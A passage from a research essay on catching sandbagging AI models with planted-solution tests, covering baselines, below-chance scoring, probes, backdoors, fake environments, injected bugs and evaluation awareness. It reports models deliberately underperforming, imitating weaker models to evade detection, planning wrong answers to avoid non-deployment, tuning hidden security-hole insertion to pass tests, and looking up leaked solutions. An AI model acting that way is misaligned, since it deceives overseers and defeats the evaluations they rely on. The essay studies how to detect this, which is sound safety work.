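The evaluator also has to choose the right measure of difficulty. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 5,000 small random 3-SAT formulas and varied the number of clauses per variable. Most models did well when this ratio was low, fell to about 10% accuracy near the satisfiability threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable, and recovered above it. An evaluator who assumed that more clauses always make a formula harder would see an honest model fail formulas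 they had rated easier and solve ones they had rated harder.

Hazra and colleagues suspect that part of the recovery occurs because models learn to associate long inputs with the answer "unsatisfiable", which is correct for most random formulas above the threshold. Planted formulas would give a different curve, since that answer is always wrong for them. With naive planting, extra clauses also make the solution easier to find. Varying the number of variables at a fixed density is probably a safer way to adjust difficulty, and the evaluator should calibrate it by running solvers and several models that have no incentive to hide their abilities.

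Access to a solver also changes the curve. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 329 combinatorial problems of 39 kinds and used a solver to establish the correct answer to each. They tested twelve models with and without a Python environment that included SAT solvers.

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
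| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |

Tools raised the accuracy of the six frontier models in the study by an average of 28 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended thinking, gained 52 points, and Pati and colleagues suggest that the solver made up for the missing reasoning. Cutting the allowance from eight rounds of tool use to four lowered some models' accuracy by up to 37 points. On an easier set of problems, however, tools lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 82.7% to 71.8%.

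An evaluator could mistake any of these differences for sandbagging, such as the gap between Sonnet 4.6's 70.5% in one set-up and 18.5% in another. The baseline therefore has to use the same tools, time limit and prompt as the test.

Even with solvers, GPT-5.5 got 19% of the problems wrong, close to the honest failure rate in the Bayesian example. Newer models would probably do better. The rate is also inflated, because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one frontier model had failed.

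### Comparison with a weaker model or a solver

If a model does worse than one that is clearly weaker, low ability is an unlikely explanation. The weaker model must not be sandbagging too, and evaluators usually choose a small, old one. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the blue team could compare all five suspect models with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest.

The comparison gave the blue team both a false negative and a false positive. The red team had built a sandbagging model called Cedar from Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the reference model. Without a password, Cedar imitated the reference model, down to the probabilities it gave each possible next word, so its mistakes looked like a small model's genuine mistakes. The blue team named Cedar as the only one of the five models fit to deploy. Another suspect, Yew, was a copy of the reference model with inert layers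 added to make it look bigger. The blue team was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, because it expected more from a model of that size.

An honest strong model can do worse than a weak one on a particular task. The reference model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent, which was better than some far larger models did.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a theorem that matches this outcome. The theorem represents each model and evaluator by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. A model that can tell apart everything a weaker one can, and more, can ignore the extra differences and give exactly the weaker model's replies, so no evaluator who sees only replies can distinguish the two. The weaker model can't imitate the stronger one, because it must give the same answer to inputs it can't tell apart. This kind of test can therefore reveal a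 real lack of ability but miss a strong model that imitates a weaker one. The theorem assumes that the imitation is exact and that the model can work out what the weaker one would answer, which may be difficult in practice.

A classical solver has some advantages as the reference, since it can't sandbag and the evaluator can measure how long it needs for each instance. Suppose a SAT solver installed in the model's own sandbox solves a planted formula in two seconds, but the model reports that it found nothing after an hour. The formula's difficulty can't explain the model's failure. The model may still have translated the problem wrongly or never thought of using the solver, but the evaluator could usually tell from the log of its commands whether either happened. No published study appears to have used a solver as a sandbagging baseline in this way, so its practical value can only be inferred.

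A solver's performance is a poor guide to what a model without tools can do. A program can easily solve a 300-variable formula that a model working in text has almost no chance of solving.

### Removing the sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues were better at restoring hidden abilities than at recognising that a model had hidden them. They trained each suspected model on a single test question with a correct worked answer from a stronger model. This restored Cedar's full performance. It would also have raised the score of Oak, the other sandbagging model, by 35 percentage points on the security tasks where it underperformed, but the team ran out of time to try it on those tasks during the game.

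The honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the reference model on a set of reasoning tasks. An improvement after training could therefore mean that the model had been sandbagging, or only that earlier tests had not drawn out its full ability. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it.

Planted problems could supply the worked answers, because the evaluator already has a solution to each instance. But a list of clique vertices doesn't show how to find them, and training on it might teach a model nothing useful. The evaluator would do better to write out a complete search on an instance that a solver can handle. The evaluator could also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each valid solution and needs only a quick check of the answer. Taylor and colleagues warn that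 a model could defeat this by failing so consistently that there are no successes to reward.

Training a model on one task also doesn't necessarily restore its performance on another. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, improved on most tasks after training on almost any one of them. Oak underperformed only on the security tasks, and training it on other tasks made no difference to its performance on those. A model like Oak might try its best on every planted-clique problem and still underperform on security tasks.

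Taylor and colleagues also tested *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, here to separate honest from dishonest statements. Probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, and the blue team would have done better if it had trusted them. But the red team had trained an honest model to overuse double negatives, which caused the probes to flag it wrongly. Adding random noise to a model's weights, which sometimes disrupts whatever makes it underperform, gave only a slight signal. The best noisy version scored about 9% higher than the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging, compared with about 4% higher where it wasn't.

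Any search for hidden behaviour has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find. In one construction, this is because finding the behaviour would mean solving the planted clique problem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends such results to deeper networks.

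### Scoring below chance

An evaluator could get evidence that a model is hiding its abilities without estimating what an honest model could do. The evaluator shows the model two instances, one planted and one null, in an order decided by a coin toss, and asks which is planted. A model that can't detect the plant will be right half the time on average, however it chooses, because nothing it can detect depends on the coin toss. Over 100 pairs, the probability that such a model gets 35 or fewer right is about 0.002. A model that scores that low has almost certainly detected a difference and chosen the wrong instance because of it.

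No published study seems to have applied below-chance testing to planted pairs. Planting would improve the test in two ways. First, planted pairs have only two options. *Below-Chance Blindness* used questions with ten, but notes that the logic is cleanest with two. Second, the evaluator's coin flip fixes the chance level for planted pairs at 50%, whereas on a knowledge question, the score of a model that doesn't know the answer depends on how tempting the wrong options are. If the plant is hidden to within ε instead of perfectly, the chance level for each pair lies between ½ − ε and ½ + ε. With ε = 0.02, the probability of 35 or fewer correct answers out of 100 is still only about 0.006.

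A sandbagging model can easily avoid detection by answering at random, because the test only catches models that avoid the correct answer on purpose. The small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* didn't do this when told to "deliberately underperform". Llama 3 8B switched to the options labelled E and F, while Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini mostly ignored the instruction. But Qwen and Phi were able to avoid correct answers when the researcher asked for the option *least* likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy dropped as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

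The preference for E and F might have come from the way the questions were written. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options so that each letter stood for different content. Llama 3 8B, told to underperform, chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was E, almost double its average of 38% when answering honestly, and 4.3% when the correct answer was A. However, it kept the same letter after rotation on only 37% of individual questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a fixed positional habit.

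*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) compared six ways of asking models to perform poorly. Telling a model to work out the correct answer and then choose a different one made it pay less attention to the question, the opposite of what Cacioli expected. Llama 3 8B chose option I on 99.9% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 87.4%, the same letter that both chose when they saw no question. Models of this size may not be able to keep track of an answer while avoiding it. With the simpler instruction to sandbag, the models also concentrated on one letter, but their accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, so they were still reading the questions.

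On a ten-option test, a sudden preference for one letter is a warning sign by itself, because the honest versions of these models spread their answers almost evenly. The same preference would be much less informative on planted pairs, because an honest model that can't tell the two apart might also always answer "the first one" and get about 50 out of 100.

A low score can also have an innocent cause. In a 10,000-vertex graph with a planted clique of 100, the planted graph has more edges than the null graph it is paired with about 69% of the time. A model that mistakenly believed planted graphs have fewer edges would get about 31 out of 100 pairs right. The evaluator could guard against this by first showing the model some labelled pairs, so that an honest model could correct its mistake. If the model still scores 31 afterwards, an honest mistake is a much less likely explanation.

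### Treating planted and null instances differently

A model that avoids a below-chance score might still give itself away through its behavior. Even if it reports after every formula that it found nothing and saw nothing unusual, the evaluator can compare how long it spent on each formula, how many programs it ran, or how it worded the report. If any of these differs systematically between planted and null formulas, the model, or a program it ran, was responding to the plant. In Mahran's terms, different replies to two inputs prove that a model can tell them apart, but identical replies leave open whether it can.

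Suppose a model gives up within ten minutes on 130 of 200 planted formulas and on 90 of 200 null ones. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator shuffles the planted and null labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large. Here that would happen in fewer than one shuffle in 10,000. Because the evaluator assigned the labels at random, the calculation needs no assumption about how an honest model with the same ability would behave. The evaluator should decide in advance what to measure, because among fifty measurements, a gap with a one in fifty chance of arising by accident will turn up about once.

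This test is also inferred from the mathematics of planting, and no trial of it has been published. The main difficulty is deciding what the model knew. A SAT solver may simplify planted formulas faster than null ones but run out of time on both, so the model would receive two identical timeouts. The evaluator should therefore separate what the model's programs did from what the model did after reading their output.

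The model's statement that it saw no difference isn't reliable either, even when the model is honest. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models eleven yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been trained to sandbag, wrongly said yes to three of them, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said yes to six. Three other ordinary models made no such mistakes. In the auditing game, chatting with the models didn't help, because the sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more often than the honest ones. A model that can't describe its own behaviour accurately might respond to a plant without being able to report it, so a mismatch between words and behaviour is clearer evidence of hidden sensitivity than of dishonesty.

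The test also misses a model that decides to hold back before it works on the problem. If the model suspects from the prompt that it is being evaluated and always stops after one perfunctory attempt, it behaves the same on planted and null formulas, because it never finds out which ones it could have solved.

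## Whether the results carry over to realistic tasks

Users rarely ask a model to find a clique in a random graph. If a model issues false certificates on random formulas, an evaluator wants to know whether it would also tell a programmer that a faulty program has no bugs. Evaluators can't use the mathematics behind the earlier tests to determine this, because the mathematics relies on features that realistic tasks lack.

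### What a realistic task lacks

Suppose an evaluator plants a bug in a company's accounting program that makes it double-count invoices dated on the last day of a month. As with a planted clique, the evaluator knows the answer in advance. But the null distribution is "accounting programs that people have written". No formula describes it, so nobody can calculate a total variation distance or a low-degree likelihood ratio. There is also no long-tested conjecture that such a bug is hard to notice.

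The bug must also be consistent with the records around it. An evaluator can add a clique to a random graph without changing anything else, but an accounting program comes with tests, a change history and old reports. If the bug is supposed to be a year old, last year's totals should be wrong too, and someone should probably have complained about them.

### The conjecture about fake environments

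The research programme behind *The Argument* uses *entanglement* to mean how closely a task ties the solver to its surroundings. *Entanglement*, an essay from the same programme, distinguishes the information an AI receives during a task from the minimum it needs to reach a given level of performance by any method. A chess-playing robot might see the whole room, but a program needs only the current position to recommend a move.

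Tasks differ in how well they tolerate missing details, and the essay tentatively offers two examples. An evaluator can easily invent a request for holiday tips, because two sentences about the traveller are enough. A tax return depends on every invoice, so if half are missing, a capable model may conclude that nobody cares about the answer.

The programme's conjecture is that building a consistent fake environment is fundamentally harder than spotting an inconsistency in one, and that the gap grows with entanglement. The evaluator has to get every detail right, because the AI needs to spot only one mistake. If each detail independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, a scenario with 1,000 details has a 37% chance of being flawless, and one with 5,000 details has less than a 1% chance.

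This arithmetic overstates the AI's advantage, because real environments contain mistakes too. If real code repositories average five contradictions and fake ones average six, and both counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), then counting contradictions gives the AI a distinguishing advantage of only 0.17. The conjecture therefore matters in practice only if fakes contain errors that real environments rarely or never contain.

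Nobody has managed to state the conjecture formally. *Open Problems* describes an attempt to define minimum entanglement through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The resulting definitions were either so loose that trivial measures satisfied them or too specific to one formalism to capture the idea. A definition also has to cover a class of tasks, because a solver built for one known task can have the answer stored and so needs no information. And it has to limit computation, because otherwise a user could avoid describing their chess position by asking for the best move in every possible position.

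The programme also lacks a definition of an indistinguishable test, and a proof would be difficult even with both definitions. Its intuition comes from complexity theory. Anyone can quickly check an inconsistency once someone points it out, but inventing a consistent world seems to require satisfying many constraints at once. Planted formulas weaken that analogy, because choosing the solution first makes it easy to satisfy thousands of constraints. An evaluator could similarly simulate a company day by day and take its emails and accounts from the simulation. Those records would agree with each other, but they would still have to agree with an outside world that the evaluator didn't simulate.

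The programme seeks to prove that an ε-indistinguishable test of a task with minimum entanglement *E* requires at least *f*(*E*) resources, where *f* grows faster than any polynomial. A counterexample would be a low-resource way to build indistinguishable tests for a broad class of highly entangled tasks. *The Argument* also accepts an empirical counterexample: a generator that fools the best available AI detectors across realistic scenarios with reasonable resources.

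### The fake-internet experiment

The programme has designed an experiment to measure the gap but hasn't built it. An AI agent makes a series of web queries. In the real condition, it receives live pages. In the test condition, software intercepts each query and returns a reply meant to convince the agent that the date is a week later than it is. The software may consult the real internet when writing these replies.

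The difficulty rises with what the software has to fake:

| Scope | What has to look a week older |
|---|---|
| One project's code repository | Changes, reported issues and the status of automatic tests |
| A list of permitted websites | The same, with the sites agreeing with each other |
| A company's internal systems | Ongoing projects and relations between colleagues |
| The whole internet | News, markets, social media, software versions and blockchains |

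The agent's scrutiny also varies. It may notice something in passing during an unrelated task, be asked afterwards "is this real?", or actively look for contradictions. In the hardest version, people write the checks by hand. The conjecture predicts that the last two cases are much harder to fake than the first two.

One of those hand-written checks is an extreme case of the asymmetry. Each Bitcoin block contains the solution to a puzzle that takes the whole network about ten minutes to solve, but anyone can verify the solution almost instantly. An evaluator would have to do roughly a week of the whole network's computation to fake next week's blocks convincingly. The software could instead return an error page for such sites, as one of the planned baselines does, but a missing site is also a clue that the setting is fake.

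Most tests don't need a fake future, though. An evaluator can work in a real environment and change one thing, like the line in the accounting program. Software engineers have planted faults in real programs for decades, so there is evidence on how well planted faults represent natural ones.

### Injected and natural bugs

A fuzzer is a program that tries to crash another program by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs. To compare fuzzers, researchers need programs with known bugs. A tool called LAVA creates these by finding input bytes that a program hardly uses and adding a crash that occurs only when those bytes have a certain value. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) notes that relatively simple techniques find every bug in LAVA-M, a popular set of such programs, because the bugs all follow one pattern.

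In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for more than 80 years of processor time. In day-long runs on one group of targets, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs. With a list of the constants in each program, it found 655. The injected bugs compare input with a constant, so the list revealed how to trigger most of them. Some newer bugs instead used a formula with three input values, but several fuzzers set two of the values to 0 or 1 and solved for the third.

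The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none. This result exaggerates the difference between injected and natural bugs, because most of the natural bugs would have shown up only with a memory-error detector that the experiments didn't use, and 17 needed different command-line options. Improved fuzzers later found three of the four natural bugs in one program, though only occasionally. The locations of the bugs are better evidence of a difference. Bundt and colleagues measured the distance from each bug to code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour, and 172 of 204 injected bugs were at most one step away. Two natural bugs that they traced by hand lay at least two functions beyond that code.

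Evidence from mutation testing is more favorable to planted faults. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small change, such as "<" replaced by "≤", and developers use mutants to check whether their tests would detect a fault. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the other tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and 17% had no counterpart among mutants.

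Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found a similar share at Google, 70% of 1,502 high-priority bugs. They inspected 50 of the remaining bugs by hand and concluded that 23 had no obvious mutation rule. These included subtle configuration errors and mistakes in a specification. Mutants can show whether a programmer implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

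Planted faults aren't always easier to detect than natural ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect. Mutants are also a better guide for some purposes than for others. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, analysed more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models and found that mutation scores helped predict which models' tests would catch real bugs introduced later. Mutation scores couldn't be used when the code might already contain the bug, because mutation analysis requires every test to pass before the code is mutated.

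The closest comparison for AI models comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review circuit descriptions, each either correct or faulty. For 42 designs, the faulty versions included both a mutant (a deliberately planted bug) and a bug that a code-writing model had produced by accident. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%), and ten of the 12 models missed more accidental bugs than mutants. An evaluator who used only mutants would have underestimated the rate of missed accidental bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas an accidental bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right.

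Mahmud also found that six of the original 120 "bugs" weren't bugs. The circuits worked, and they failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of all the apparent misses. An evaluator can't prove that a realistic task contains a planted flaw as easily as they can prove that a graph contains a planted clique, which only requires listing the clique's vertices.

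### More natural plants

Recent tools for making coding tasks try to remove these giveaways. *SWE-Hub* (2026) notes that the injected change usually sits close to the failing test and that the task description often reveals the cause. Real failures more often involve several modules, and users report symptoms rather than causes. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates injected machine-learning bugs for realism from 1 to 5. The lowest-rated bugs are open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it, while the highest-rated resemble honest mistakes, such as an unsuitable activation function that runs without an error.

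Bugs that a coding agent introduces by accident may make better planted problems than bugs it is told to insert. *BugPilot* (2025) found that an agent told to insert a bug typically produced one far simpler than a real bug. It then had the agent add a feature and kept the attempts that broke existing tests. These accidental bugs were harder for three models to fix than any of the deliberate ones. The evaluator does not choose the bug with this method, but still knows that it exists and which tests expose it. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), which learns from past bug fixes, reports synthetic bugs about as difficult as tasks that human experts designed.

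In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced Python programmers tried to tell synthetic bugs from real ones. They labelled 45% of the synthetic bugs and 35% of the real ones as synthetic, a distinguishing advantage of about 0.10. With only 377 labels, the true figure could be from about 0 to 0.20. An advantage of 0.10 per bug would grow to about 0.5 if someone judged fifty bugs from the same source independently and counted the "synthetic" labels. A model that can run the code and read its whole history might do much better than a person answering a survey.

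### Airport X-rays and industrial formulas

Airport security also plants fake threats in real surroundings. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Because the bag is real, the software has to simulate little beyond the weapon and a natural overlap with the bag's contents.

The frequency of the fakes causes a different problem. Real weapons are very rare, and visual search experiments have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If fakes appear often, a screener's success on them may overstate how well the same person would spot real weapons without them. The fakes may also keep screeners alert, which helps security but changes the behaviour being measured. A model given a planted flaw in every tenth file might likewise check more carefully than it does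 in ordinary work.

SAT solvers show that even a ranking by ability may not carry over. Solvers that learn a new clause from each dead end can handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables, such as those used to check computer chips. The same solvers can fail on random formulas with under a thousand variables near the satisfiability threshold, where there is no structure to exploit. Local search programs often do well on satisfiable random formulas and badly on industrial ones. A model's results on planted random formulas may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would schedule a factory's work.

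### Recognising a test and recognising reality

A realistic task can also fail as a test if the model recognises that it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reproduce a case in which this changed the result in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. After reading that a high biology score would prevent its deployment, Claude 3.7 planned to answer some questions incorrectly. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour and gave the correct answers instead.

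Evaluators can check whether a model responds differently to questions that look like tests by asking each question in two forms, a formal one that reads like an exam and a casual one with the spelling of a hurried user. In an experiment on biosecurity questions, three frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were told to fail any question that looked like a laboratory's capability test. Their accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions. Without those instructions, the wording made a negligible difference. The experiment shows that the models can use a question's wording to decide when to sandbag, but it doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

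Planted problems are well suited to comparing how a model behaves on benchmarks and on realistic tasks. An evaluator could present the same planted formula once as a benchmark item and once, with the variables renamed, as a hospital's staff rota. Both versions have a solution, and they are equally difficult apart from the work of translating the rota into logic. The comparison would still miss a model that recognizes the rota as a test.

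Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, which is whether a finite set of test results can establish a hidden property of a model that may respond to signs of testing. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, rejects it if it ever inserts a security hole, and otherwise uses it for 10,000 real tasks. Suppose the assistant's only goal is to insert holes and it can't tell tests from real use. Its best strategy is to insert a hole with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 on each task. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about ten holes in real use.

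The outcome changes if the assistant sometimes sees proof of whether a task is a test or real work. If tests often contain such proof and real work doesn't, a task without it is probably real. The assistant misbehaves on those tasks, so a test made well enough to contain no such proof can catch it. But if real work often contains something no test could include, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees that, however many tests are run.

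Besides hiding the plant, the evaluator has to ask what ordinary work contains that the test lacks. *The Argument* calls a model's ability to recognise real situations "deployment awareness", and points out that the model often needs the current dates and live data that reveal a situation is real to do its job. It also cites Tomas Gavenčiak's distinction between whether a clue is present in a model's activations, whether the model can use it under ordinary prompting, and whether it changes what the model does. Most measurements of evaluation awareness cover the first two, but a test is misleading only if the clue changes what the model does. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether more capable AI will help test makers more than it helps models recognise tests.

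### Leaked solutions

An evaluator could avoid artificial faults by using real problems that somebody has already solved, but the model can often find the solutions. In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation records for such cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the solver must obtain a secret string, GPT-5 found the answer or a walkthrough online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. Agents also found a solution string left in a configuration file. On 498 tasks based on past software bugs, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

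These confirmed cases are few, though CAISI's search may have missed some. The effect on scores can be larger elsewhere. CAISI reports that when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intention, even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score then no longer measures the intended skill.

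A freshly planted problem has no walkthrough online, but a model with web access can still find the solution. If an evaluator plants a bug in a public library, the model can download the original and compare the two files. The evaluator has to use private code or cut off access to the original, and cutting off access may make the environment look less real. The evaluator should also keep the witness and the planting program off any machine the model can reach.

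Publishing a method is safer for random instances than for realistic ones. An evaluator can reveal how it plants a clique, because the secret is which vertices it picked at random. A realistic environment works partly because the model doesn't know how evaluators build such environments. *The Argument* warns that descriptions of evaluations end up in training data, so each generation of models learns more about how people tested the previous one.

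### Proving that the witness came first

Secrecy creates a problem of trust, since outsiders can't see whether the evaluator really knew the answer beforehand. A cryptographic hash solves it. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and with a good one nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same fingerprint. The evaluator can use it as follows:

1. Write a file with the instance, its label ("planted" or "null"), the witness if there is one, and a long random string.
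2. Publish the file's hash before the test.
3. Publish the file afterwards, so that anyone can recompute the hash and check the witness.

The random string stops the model from using the hash to find the planted clique. Without it, the model could hash a file for each of the 792 possible cliques in the twelve-vertex graph and see which one matched. The evaluator should also publish a hash for every null instance, because publishing hashes only for planted instances would reveal which ones are planted.

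The hash proves that the evaluator had the witness before seeing the model's answer and didn't relabel instances afterwards. It can't show that the evaluator kept the file secret or worded the question fairly.

### A procedure for checking transfer

Without a proof that a realistic plant is hidden, the evaluator has to measure how well anyone can find it. Nobody appears to have carried out the full check for planted-solution tests of AI models, but its parts are familiar from the work on bugs:

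1. Collect natural tasks with established answers, such as bugs that a company has fixed but never disclosed, and plant similar tasks in similar material.
2. Put some projects aside. A classifier that has seen every project may learn to recognise the projects instead of the plants.
3. Train classifiers on the remaining projects to label tasks as planted or natural. Start with simple ones that use length, wording and the position of the fault, then give labelled examples to a strong AI model.
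4. Give the classifiers whatever the tested model will have, including its files, tools, time and web access. A classifier without web access would never notice that a planted bug is missing from the public version of a library.
5. Measure the distinguishing advantage on the projects set aside, both for single tasks and for sets as large as the tested model will see.
6. Run the tested model and several reference models on both kinds of task, and compare their success rates, false claims and effort.

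The fifth step needs many tasks. If a classifier does no better than chance on 200 tasks of each kind, the 95% margin of error on its advantage is still about 0.10. Narrowing it to 0.02, the value of ε in the earlier false-certificate example, requires about 4,800 tasks of each kind. Few collections of natural tasks with undisclosed answers are that large.

The tested model may be better at spotting planted problems than any one classifier, and it may hide what it notices if asked. Evaluators should therefore try several models and rely on the best result.

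| Classifiers separate the two kinds | Models perform alike on both | What the evaluator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Results on planted tasks probably hold for natural tasks of this kind. |
| Yes | Yes | Planted tasks measure the ability of a model that is trying, but a strategic model could treat them differently. |
| No | No | The classifiers missed a difference, perhaps in difficulty. |
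| Yes | No | Planted results need correction before they say anything about natural tasks. |

In the third row, the model's responses distinguish the two kinds, which the classifiers failed to do. In Mahmud's comparison, the reviewers' verdicts alone separate mutants from accidental bugs with an advantage of about 0.04, because mutants were easier to catch. Nothing suggests that the reviewers suspected a test.

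The reference models help the evaluator tell whether the planted tasks are harder or the tested model is recognizing them. If the reference models all do worse on planted tasks by about the same amount, the planted tasks are probably harder, and the evaluator can allow for that. But if the reference models fix about 70% of both kinds, while the tested model fixes 80% of the natural bugs and 50% of the planted ones, the tested model is probably reacting to something in the planted tasks. The evaluator can look for the features that best predict its failures, remove them from a fresh set of planted tasks, and see whether the gap closes.
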